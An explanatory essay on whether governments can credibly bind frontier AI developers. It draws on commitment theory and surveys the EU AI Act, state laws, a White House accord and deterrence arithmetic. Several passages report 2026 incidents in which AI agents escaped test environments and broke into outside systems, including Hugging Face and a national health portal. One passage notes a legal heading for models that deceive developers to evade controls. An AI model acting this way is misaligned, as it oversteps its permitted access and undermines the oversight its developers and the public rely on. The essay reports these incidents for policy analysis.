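# Can governments credibly constrain frontier AI, and can they be trusted with the power to do so?

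## What would it mean for a government to constrain frontier AI, and why does trust matter?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems developers build on them. A model at the frontier one year can be ordinary the next, so a law that names particular models soon goes out of date. A small number of companies, most of them American, train these models, and a single model may write software, answer medical questions and help someone plan a cyberattack. Governments regulate these companies, much as they regulate makers of drugs or aircraft. Much of the difficulty arises because the same governments also buy and use the models.

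To hold a developer to a binding limit, a government needs state capacity, which Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, defines as a government's ability to achieve its policy goals. Other writers list specific competencies. The Niskanen Center's *Good data on good government* names raising taxes, keeping order and providing public goods. The broad definition suits AI better, because supervising a software company is not quite any of those, but it doesn't show that a state can be strong in one kind of capacity and weak in another. *State Institutions at the Forefront of Democratic Resilience* (Kelemen and Knutsen, 2026) separates administrative capacity (hiring on merit, impartial officials, predictable enforcement) from coercive capacity (control of territory and effective armed forces). Holding an AI company to a limit mostly takes administrative capacity.

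### Four conditions

A limit on developers binds them only if four conditions hold. Officials must be able to see what developers do, including which models they are training, what their safety tests found and what has recently gone wrong inside the company. They must be able to judge what they see, which takes people who can tell a rigorous test from one done for appearances. They need the legal power to act, for instance to demand documents, fine a company or stop a release. And they must be willing to use that power even when doing so has downsides, such as losing a lead over a rival country or angering voters who like the product.

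None of these makes up for the lack of another. Pahlka gives an example from government software. A US law on information security gives agencies about 300 protective measures to choose from, and a competent team should pick the ones that fit its project. The managers and compliance officers who must approve a launch mostly lack the knowledge to tell which ones fit, so they demand all 300. That adds months or years and takes time away from testing that would have made the software safer. Pahlka thinks the law is good, but security gets worse anyway. An agency that had to approve a developer's safety measures without enough experts of its own could easily make the same mistake.

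A legislature can pay for experts and pass a law that gives the government access to a company's files. It is harder to ensure that the government is willing to act, because nobody can observe that willingness until acting requires a sacrifice. Developers have to guess whether the government will act, and they plan accordingly.

### Why a sincere threat can fail

A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others believe because whoever makes it will still have reason, or be obliged, to keep it later. The classic account of why governments struggle to make one is *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977). It describes a government that has an agreed goal, knows exactly what its actions will do, and always chooses the best policy for the current situation. Such a government still does worse than one that follows a well-chosen rule, because people act today on what they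 expect the government to do tomorrow, and choosing policy afresh each time ignores this.

Their simplest example is a flood plain. Suppose society is better off if nobody builds there, but once there are houses, dams and levees are worth their cost. The government can announce that it will never build a levee, but people who want to live there expect it to build one anyway once there are enough houses to protect. So they build houses, and the government then builds levees. A law against building on the plain would have prevented both.

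The mathematics shows exactly what goes missing. Take two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ stand for the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ for what people do, and S for the social goal, which depends on all four. A government that waits until the second period treats x₁ as settled, and picks π₂ so that

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

A government that could bind itself at the start would also count the effect of π₂ on x₁, since people choose x₁ with the later policy in mind:

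∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂x₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁) = 0

The added term is, in effect, the value of being believed. It is zero only if people ignore future policy when making their early choices, or if those choices don't affect the goal. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that the plan that was best at the outset is no longer best when it is time to carry it out. It arises because nothing makes later policymakers care about the expectations people formed earlier. Kydland and Prescott insist that shortsightedness is not the cause, since their policymaker weighs the whole future correctly at every step.

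An AI regulator is in much the same position. It may announce that it will withdraw any model whose developer breaks the safety rules. But by the time it discovers a breach, hospitals, banks and government ministries may depend on the model, and withdrawing it would hurt all of them. A developer that foresees this has a reason to release its model early and get it widely adopted. The theory can't establish whether developers do reason this way, but it does provide an argument for pre-deployment testing, which means examining a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release, when no one depends on it yet.

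The economists' remedy, a fixed rule that leaves little to discretion, suits AI less well. A ban on building in a flood plain can stand for decades, but a rule that specifies which AI systems are dangerous may need updating within two years, and whoever has the authority to update it can also weaken it. AI regulation seems to need discretion over the details combined with a firm obligation to enforce.

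### How a government binds itself

In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) study how the body that makes the rules can be obliged to keep them, using England before and after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. They write that a ruler can win belief by building a record of kept promises or by accepting constraints that leave no room to break them. They find that the record alone has rarely been enough, because rulers under strain stop caring about it, as when a king who may lose his throne in this year's war gives little weight to his credit ten years from now.

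The Stuart kings show this. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. At the end of the year he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew. He then paid them nothing for several years. His son Charles I cut the rate to 8 percent and did not repay the principal until 1628.

After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan or raise a tax, and Parliament gained the right to audit government spending. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will, and because two kings had already been dethroned, the threat of removing another was real. Lenders responded quickly, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Interest on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to 3 percent in the 1730s. The limits made the English state stronger because a government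 that could no longer cheat its creditors could borrow enough to fight France.

Parliament also did not simply take over the king's bad habits. The Crown had to propose any spending, Parliament had to authorise it, and independent courts constrained both. Anyone who wanted a private favour at public expense had to get past all three.

One country's history cannot isolate a cause, and North and Weingast concede that economic conditions contributed to the growth in debt, though they doubt that those conditions explain why it was so sudden. A more important limit here is that vetoes protect the people who hold them, so the new promise protected those with a voice in Parliament, who were the holders of wealth.

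### A threat to companies and a promise to citizens

To constrain frontier AI, a government must make two credible commitments. It must convince companies that it will punish violations, and convince citizens that officials will not use the powers and systems they acquire in the process against critics, opponents or the general public.

Making a government able to constrain AI companies partly conflicts with making it trustworthy. Secrecy and wide discretion make a regulator more threatening to a company but harder for anyone else to trust. An extra veto makes abuse more difficult, but it also gives a company another chance to delay action. The English lenders mostly wanted the Crown to do less, so more vetoes suited them. It is harder to design a state that will act against a rich and popular company but never against a peaceful protester.

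The threat of punishment gives a company reason to obey a rule only if the company expects officials to leave it alone when it complies. If officials punish companies for political reasons, a developer can't protect itself by obeying the rules and does better to court the people in power. Courts that can strike down arbitrary orders therefore give companies more reason to obey lawful ones. Trust also helps the government learn more, because engineers will speak more freely to an agency that they expect to use the information for its stated purpose.

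James Madison described the general dilemma in *The Federalist 51* (1788), while arguing for the new US Constitution. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed the essay, but internal evidence points to Madison.) A government must first be able to control the governed, and then something must "oblige it to controul itself". Elections are the main control, but Madison thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions" that don't depend on anyone's good character. Members of each branch therefore have the constitutional means and personal motives to resist the other branches. Federalism adds a "double security", because the people divide power between national and state governments, and each government then divides its share among its branches.

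Madison thought the legislature was naturally the dominant branch in a republic, and he wanted to strengthen the executive against it. With AI, the main worry is the executive, which commands the police, the army and the intelligence services.

### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a theory of political development around a similar balance. Their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor* plots a country's history as a path on a graph, with the power of society on one axis and the power of the state on the other. Liberty survives in a corridor between the two axes. On one side is the "despotic Leviathan", a state that dominates its society, and on the other is the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights. To stay in the corridor, state and society have to grow more powerful together. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the "Red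 Queen effect", which MIT News explains as a reference to a race in *Through the Looking-Glass*.

*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) models the mechanism formally. Elites invest in state capacity, citizens invest in their ability to organise, and the two sides use these strengths to compete for control of policy. Adding strength becomes easier once a side has passed a certain threshold, so small early differences can grow into large ones. Prussia and Switzerland both began inside the Holy Roman Empire with similar institutions, but Prussia became despotic while Switzerland developed a capable state that answered to its people. Montenegro, as mountainous as Switzerland and with similar clans, hardly built a state at all before the twentieth century.

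In this model, balanced states end up with the most capacity. A state that already dominates its society has little reason to keep building capacity, whereas one that faces an organised public has to keep up. Extra state power can move a weak country into the corridor but push a balanced one out of it, so whether it is good for AI to strengthen government depends on the country.

Some statistical evidence suggests that a state can be both capable and restrained. Kelemen and Knutsen report that, in data going back to 1789, democracies with high administrative capacity were less likely to be dismantled by their own elected leaders. Coercive capacity did not reduce that risk, and neither kind of capacity reduced the risk of overthrow by outsiders such as military officers. The protection presumably came from officials who applied the law impartially even when a leader wanted otherwise, so it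 may not extend to a state that replaces many of those officials with software.

### How advanced AI could push a society out

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the corridor to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They examine its effects on individual officials, organisations and the democratic process, and find both gains and dangers at each level.

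For the individual official, the key idea is discretion, the room to judge a case on its merits. A US federal inventory that began in 2023 collected more than 1,000 government uses of AI, most of which produced data, simplified it or advised a human. A more capable system could make the judgement itself, which might be fairer. The US tax agency's automated audits fall heavily on people who claim a credit for low earners, partly because their returns are simple enough for crude software. Better software could audit the complicated returns of the rich. But automating judgement also makes total enforcement possible. Drivers routinely roll through stop signs at empty junctions, and police officers let most of them go. When Tesla's driving software did the same, the federal road safety regulator had it recalled. Many laws are tolerable only because nobody enforces them to the letter. There is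 also nobody to punish when an AI official makes a mistake, and if many agencies use the same underlying model, they may all make the same mistake.

Bullock and colleagues expect organisations to drift towards "system-level" bureaucracy, in which a central system decides cases and few or no front-line staff remain. An agency might become one large AI system that copies itself as the workload requires, or it might keep its separate offices and put an AI agent in each. Bullock and colleagues present both as possible improvements, but the single system requires much more trust, because whoever controls it controls the whole agency, while separate offices can at least be set up to check each other. They rank centralised control as perhaps the most important danger on their list, and call decision-making by very few people incompatible with the institutions of a free society.

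AI could also change the democratic process. Researchers have begun to test "digital twins", models that learn a citizen's preferences and could one day comment or vote on that person's behalf. AI might also draft and rank the proposals that people vote on. If the twins were accurate, more citizens would be heard on more questions. But anyone able to manipulate the twins or the agenda could influence the outcome. The government's dependence on the people, which Madison called the primary control on government, would then rely on systems that the government itself might operate.

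Private actors' use of AI could lead to an absent state. A government can regulate only what is legible to it, the political scientist James C. Scott's term for what a state can measure. AI makes far more of society legible to officials, for example by letting them analyse footage from every street camera continuously. But it also helps private actors hide behind complex financial structures, fake identities or the volume of activity that billions of AI agents would generate. Organisations that run on thousands of such agents might outcompete older institutions, and hostile groups could use AI to disrupt elections or coordinate an insurgency. A government that adopts AI much more slowly than everyone else could lose control and then legitimacy. Pahlka's worry that safeguards can become barriers applies here, because keeping AI out of government may not be the cautious choice.

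### What the framework leaves unmeasured

The corridor explains why people who fear a state that is too powerful and people who fear one that is too weak can both be right about AI. It is much less useful for judging how close a country is to either edge, because Bullock and colleagues offer no measurements and no threshold at which a society leaves the corridor, and the book itself doesn't plot any country's path.

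Attempts to fill the gap have had mixed results. *The Expansive Corridor* (Murphy and O'Reilly, 2023) used a historical dataset of state capacity to test whether a balance between state and society predicts growth in both, and found very little evidence that it does. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) had four AI models score the power of the state and of society in twelve countries, decade by decade, up to 2020. The models placed most countries where the book does. Their scores for society's power broadly followed an established expert index, but in most countries the decade-to-decade changes in their scores for state power showed almost no correlation with the expert measure. This is partly because that measure tracks control of territory, which barely changes in settled states. The models had also very likely seen the expert data in training, so even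 where their scores agree with it, the agreement is weak evidence that the scores are accurate.

A deeper problem is what counts as society. Catalyst's *Book Review* argues that Acemoglu and Robinson never define it well enough. This matters for frontier AI because their framework has only two axes, state and society, so an AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars counts as part of society, along with unions, churches, newspapers and voters. A company that can defy the government then adds to society's measured strength, even though ordinary people gain no control over the company or the government. Citizens could lose to a state that controls the companies, to companies that no state can control, or to an alliance of the two, and the corridor clearly identifies only some of these dangers. It works best as a list of dangers to look for, since little evidence supports it as a forecast.

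A government can use access to unreleased models to protect people, but it can also use the same access in dangerous ways. Suppose an agency wants to test whether a developer's new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software. It has to have the model search for some, so a successful test also produces a list of flaws. The agency can send the list to the software's makers for repair, or give it to an intelligence service, which can use the flaws to break into the phones of foreign spies or of journalists at home. The developer could not tell from watching the test which of these the agency would do.

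## What limits bind AI companies today, and would they be enforced?

By December 2026, the EU and California had laws in force that bind frontier developers, and New York and Illinois had passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government could bind nearly all the leading companies at once, but it had asked them for a signed promise instead. These arrangements differ widely in what they require and in the consequences of a breach.

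### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mostly regulates particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate chapter applies directly to frontier developers because it covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2025, any company that brings a new general-purpose model to the EU market has had to keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

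Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. They must then test the model (including by attacking it as a hostile user would), assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which most of the leading Western developers have signed, adds detail. For instance, it gives developers five days to send a first report after a serious cybersecurity breach.

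These duties applied for a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw or recall a model, as a Commission spokesman told reporters on 11 September. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

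In that summer's incidents, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic models under test broke into several outside organisations. Both companies were testing the models internally at the time, and it isn't clear that the AI Act covers such testing. A legal analysis, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If a developer never releases the model that did the damage, the duties to test it and report on it may never have applied.

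The Act's preamble excuses purely internal use only where it doesn't affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that a model that breaks into other people's computers fails that condition, and that testing is part of the life of any model the company later sells. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach, and a court may have to settle the point. The legislators wrote the chapter with finished products in mind, but some of the worst behaviour so far came from models still in development.

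### Three state laws

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires each company to write its own rules and follow them. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also prohibits retaliation against employees who report such dangers.

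A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, so a hack like the one on Hugging Face would have to qualify under another heading. The most likely one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, but it excludes behaviour that a test was designed to bring out. It is debatable whether such a hack would qualify under that heading.

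Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. The law gives the state no power to hold back a release or to recall a model.

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but cuts the reporting deadline to 72 hours. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for developers above the same $500 million threshold. The attorney general again brings the cases, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also creates an office inside the state's financial regulator, with a permanent staff whose only job is to oversee the developers.

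The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California's SB 53 lets a company decide whether to bring in outsiders, so state officials may have only the company's word that it follows its framework. The Illinois law also covers development as well as release. But Huxiu cautions that the main disclosure duties in the state laws still begin when a company deploys a model. Activity before then is reviewed indirectly, through the audits and the assessments of internal use.

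### The federal promise

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the lunch beforehand, but Microsoft is not among the six.

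Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment. It should look for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and make sure its models do not hack into systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each check that this monitoring works. They report to an independent board committee, which must make sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and acknowledged that it might one day make sense to turn the measures into law.

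The company chooses the auditor, and the reports go to its own directors. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority receives them. The accountability test in Rost (2026), *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, fits this case well. It requires that someone be able to see what the company does, make it justify itself before a competent body, and impose consequences if the justification is poor. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical AI as strong on this test, partly because the agency can recall a device. Under the accord, a committee of directors sees the evidence and hears the explanation, and only the people who run or own the company can impose consequences.

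Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that break it but did not specify any. One legal route is through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which can sue companies for deceiving the public and has done so when firms broke their published privacy promises. A developer that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it might face the same claim. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and, as Duball noted, left out the FTC.

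The executive order that Trump signed the same day tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and places no duties on developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, explains that the two terms have the same legal meaning for now. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress. If Congress changed the federal definition, the scope of any statute that relies on it would change too.

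On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to work out what the federal government should do about AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are the FTC's chairman, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) says the group must report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibility. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says the 120 days began on 15 October, when the group adopted its charter, which makes the report due in mid-February 2027.

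Its leaders have already warned companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". But the warning specified no penalty, and the group discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. The group does plan a system through which developers would give the government early notice of hacks and other failures, which would let officials see more than they can under the accord alone. But the Pentagon's technology chief will build the system, and the head of the intelligence agencies chairs the group, so reports of newly found software weaknesses would reach defence and intelligence officials, who can use them for purposes other than fixing the software.

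### What a breach costs

A simple way to judge whether a penalty will work is to treat the breach as a gamble, as the economist Gary Becker did for crime in general in the 1960s. A company obeys a rule if

p × (F + R) > B

Here p is the chance that an enforcer detects the breach and penalises it, F is the fine, and B is what the company gains from the breach. R is whatever else the company would lose, such as customers, access to a market or money in lawsuits.

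The largest possible fines look very different next to a large company's revenue.

| Maximum fine | Share of revenue at $500 million a year | Share of revenue at $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, per violation, or RAISE, first violation: $1 million | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| RAISE, later violation: $3 million | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| EU AI Act: 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% or slightly more | 3% ($1.5 billion) |

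A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes, and would take in the EU's maximum fine in eleven days.

Suppose this company could release a model a month early by skipping tests that its published framework promises, and that the head start is worth $500 million, or 1% of its annual revenue. If p is one half, F + R must exceed $1 billion for obeying to be more profitable. A $1 million fine is a thousandth of that. If the fine were the only penalty, the company would profit from breaking the rule even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine is large enough by itself if p is above one third.

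Even for a smaller company, the state fines are low compared with what it could gain from a violation. At $500 million in revenue, a gain of 1% is $5 million, five times the maximum fine for a first violation. A fine set as a percentage of revenue grows with the company, so it deters companies of any size roughly equally.

Real fines usually fall below the maximum, which weakens the European threat too. In 2023 Ireland's data regulator fined Meta a record €1.2 billion for breaking EU privacy law. That was about 1% of Meta's revenue, and the law allows up to 4%. A 1% fine would cost the imaginary developer $500 million, exactly what it gained, so it would be no worse off even if it were certain to be fined.

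So much depends on R, which can be much larger than any fine. If a fifth of the developer's revenue comes from Europe, an order that takes its models off the market there for three months costs it $2.5 billion in sales. Lawsuits can also be expensive. According to Duball, Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A court can also count more than one violation under SB 53, though it would take a thousand violations for the penalties to reach $1 billion.

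The state laws can therefore matter even though their fines are small. Journalists, investors and plaintiffs can hold a company to its published framework, and whistleblower protections make them more likely to hear of a breach. Both effects work through p and R. But they depend on outsiders finding out and on customers caring enough to leave, and few may leave if the company's model is the best one available.

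Nobody at OpenAI chose to hack Hugging Face, but the gamble still describes 2026 if B is the money and time that a company saves by taking fewer precautions. The model then predicts that companies will take too little care, and some evidence supports this. According to Duball, The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the hack while executives pressed for faster testing. A penalty can correct this only if managers connect it to the precautions they skipped, and it works less well if they regard an incident as bad luck.

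### Would the enforcer go through with it?

The chance p equals d × w, where d is the chance that the enforcer finds out and w is the chance that it is willing to act once it knows. If d is 0.8 and w is 0.25, p is only 0.2, and the developer in the example obeys only if F + R exceeds $2.5 billion, which is well above the largest fine the EU could impose on it.

The Commission's willingness to act raises the same problem as Kydland and Prescott's flood plain. A recall is its strongest sanction, but also the one it would least like to use once Europeans rely on the model. Users' losses would begin at once, while the benefit, a more careful industry, would come later and be hard to see. A fine is easier to carry out because it moves money from the company to the public and leaves users with a working product. A regulator may therefore be more credible if it threatens a 2% fine that it will certainly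 impose than a recall that everyone expects it to avoid. The regulator could also stop a company from releasing its next model while the old one stays on sale.

Enforcers also differ in what they stand to lose. Few frontier developers are European, so a penalty would put few EU jobs and little tax revenue at risk, although it might provoke the US government. California collects a lot of tax from the companies it would be suing, but its attorney general is elected and can gain politically from suing an unpopular company. Of the three, the federal government has the most reason to overlook a breach, because it wants American companies to stay ahead of China's and uses their models itself.

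The EU's AI Office has begun by requesting information from developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the office's powers took effect. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from TIC's en la Web, reports that the requests went to more than thirty developers, and that some concerned the safety of advanced models and others concerned copyright and transparency. A developer that gives misleading answers risks the full 3% fine. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews reporting, adds that the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacks because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

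These letters are a real but low-risk form of enforcement, because asking a company for documents does not harm users or commit the Commission to act if the answers are bad. In early December, such requests were still the only publicly known actions against model developers under the Act. That pace is normal for a regulator four months into the job, so it is weak evidence of whether the Commission would impose a large fine. Developers would learn more about the Commission's resolve from even a modest fine for a misleading answer than from its spokesmen.

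California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, which it alleges was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). The case was less than three weeks old in early December, so no court had yet ruled on whether the allegations are true or what the company would have to pay. Still, the suit shows that a state was willing to take one of its most valuable companies to court within four months of an incident. In the model, this raises w, at least for incidents that make headlines. It may also raise R, because a court case can make internal documents public.

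Private parties can sue too, though not under SB 53. A legal advocacy group and a law firm have filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco under California's anti-hacking law. They argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence, Duball reports. Hugging Face, the victim with the clearest grievance, made no public claim against OpenAI and instead formed a partnership with it to repair the damage, according to Huxiu. Companies that depend on frontier developers for business have reasons to settle quietly, so a system that relies on victims' complaints would miss some breaches.

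### The case for voluntary commitments

Supporters of the accord can point to its speed. It followed the Hugging Face attack by about two months, whereas the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until more than five years later. On paper, the accord may also cover more than the Act, because it asks companies to monitor their models during training, while the EU's powers over unreleased models are in doubt.

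Another advantage is expertise, since the people who understand a new model best usually work for the company that built it. Trump said that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. Companies may also tell each other, or the government, more about a failure if the admission can't be used to fine them. Some recent promises go beyond what US law requires. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give independent evaluators the same access as employees and to let them publish their findings with few redactions.

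A shared promise could also help companies that would like to be careful but fear falling behind. If each developer would test for another month as long as its rivals did the same, an agreement can get them all to do the extra testing without fines. Mark Zuckerberg told reporters after signing, "The idea is that this isn't the only thing we will ever do."

A careful company has to know whether its rivals are keeping their word, but the accord sends each company's audit to its own board, where rivals can't see it. In the deterrence model, F is zero, and R is close to zero as long as a breach stays secret. A developer that doubts the others then has a reason to cut corners before they do. Auditors may not help much if they depend on the companies for income. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that developers have often paid the same outside reviewers for testing work and have hired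 away their staff, and it calls for independent funding.

Exempting companies from punishment doesn't guarantee candour either. OpenAI was slow to tell Australia's government that one of its agents had broken into the country's public health portal, even though it didn't risk a fine under an AI law by disclosing this. The EU's experience suggests that companies volunteer less than a regulator wants to know. After reading what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose, the AI Office decided to use its legal powers to ask for more.

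A law can still make use of the companies' knowledge. SB 53 does this by letting developers write their own safety rules and making them liable for breaking them. But the threat of penalties gives companies a reason to promise less or to keep their promises vague. New York and Illinois respond with a standing office and outside audits, which can expose empty safety rules, though they can't forbid them.

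The state laws may also strengthen the accord. Suppose that in 2027 an auditor tells a board committee that its company's monitoring has failed, and the directors do nothing. No one in the federal government is entitled to the auditor's report. But if the failure creates a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, an employee who works on such risks can report the failure to California's attorney general, and SB 53 forbids the company to retaliate.

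## Why have governments been slow to regulate frontier AI?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years later, the United States still had no federal law on the safety of frontier models, the EU had only just begun to enforce its own, and the UK government had put off the bill it promised in 2024. Common explanations are the speed of the technology, the industry's money, competition with China, the hope of economic growth, and disputes over which government should write the rules. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others. Some experienced policy analysts also think waiting was the right choice.

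### A technology that outruns the law

The pacing problem is the gap between a technology and the law that governs it when the technology changes faster. The EU ran into this problem with the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models because its drafters had single-purpose software in mind. Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared in the middle of the negotiations. By the time the Commission could enforce that chapter, the agent break-ins had raised doubts about its reach.

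The speed of AI development can't be the whole explanation, because some legislatures have kept up. California enacted SB 53 within its 2025 session, while Congress faced the same models that year and passed nothing like it. The pacing problem is a better explanation for gaps in AI laws than for the absence of any law.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a related difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Officials can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A city that rebuilt itself around the car before anyone understood the harm from exhaust fumes would struggle to undo the work. Collingridge advised officials to prefer decisions they could reverse without much difficulty if they turned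 out to be wrong.

In 2022 a legislator could honestly say that nobody knew what to regulate. That was much less convincing by the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their own models had broken into outside systems. Still, a legislator who knows that a danger exists may not know which tests would catch it or how strict a limit should be. Every new technology raises this problem, so it can't explain why one government acts years before another.

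### A race against a growing industry

Part of Collingridge's dilemma is that an established technology is expensive to change. In *Regulating AI*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference, Callander (2025) adds that even a government willing to pay for the change may no longer have the political power to make it.

The argument assumes a policymaker who wants what is best for society but doesn't yet know which rules would achieve it. She learns mainly by watching people use the technology, so she learns faster when the industry grows faster. But growth also gives the industry political power, which it uses to block or reshape rules it dislikes. She can't ignore this pressure, because politicians respond most to groups that can deliver votes.

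Callander sets this out in words, without equations or data, but a little notation makes the logic clearer. Let n be the size of the industry, L the size at which the policymaker has seen enough to write a good rule, and B the size at which the industry can block one. She can pass a good rule only while

L ≤ n < B

If B is smaller than L, that moment never comes. Suppose the industry's revenue starts at zero and grows by $10 billion a year, that the industry can block rules once revenue reaches $20 billion, and that she needs to watch it reach $50 billion before she understands it. The industry can block rules after two years, but she isn't ready until after five. Halving the growth rate would postpone the harm, but she would still be too late, because she would also learn more slowly and the two dates would become four years and ten.

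She can win the race only by changing L or B. Testing models before release lowers L, because officials learn about dangers without waiting for the industry to grow. Callander thinks such testing can teach officials only so much, since many of a technology's effects on society appear only once people use it. The chapter's own proposals raise B. One is to give the job to an independent agency that lobbyists find harder to influence through Congress. Another is to split up the industry's functions, so that the companies with the most money are not also the ones with the most employees and public sympathy.

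Callander's main conclusion is that a public-spirited government may discover the right rule only when it can no longer pass it. A second conclusion is that politics can stop the technology itself from improving. The first companies to succeed can lobby for standards that suit their own methods. Later companies then have a reason to copy those methods instead of trying better ones, because the rules could be turned against a company with a different approach.

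The argument has large gaps. Callander estimates neither L nor B, so nobody can tell from it whether AI has already passed the point of no return. Callander also treats the government as one policymaker, but in the United States a company that wins in Congress can still lose in California. Money alone doesn't make an industry powerful. Callander writes that it also matters how many votes depend on the industry, how the public feels about it, and where its supporters live. The 2026 US midterm elections were an early test of how much the AI industry could do with a lot of money and little public sympathy.

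### Lobbying and the 2026 midterms

Federal lobbying by AI companies has grown quickly from a low base. The watchdog POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any big technology company.

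These totals don't show what the lobbyists asked for. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a summary of Financial Times reporting, puts Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 at $3.53 million and OpenAI's at $2.22 million. Anthropic supports stronger safeguards than most of the industry, so some of the growth in lobbying has probably been in favour of regulation.

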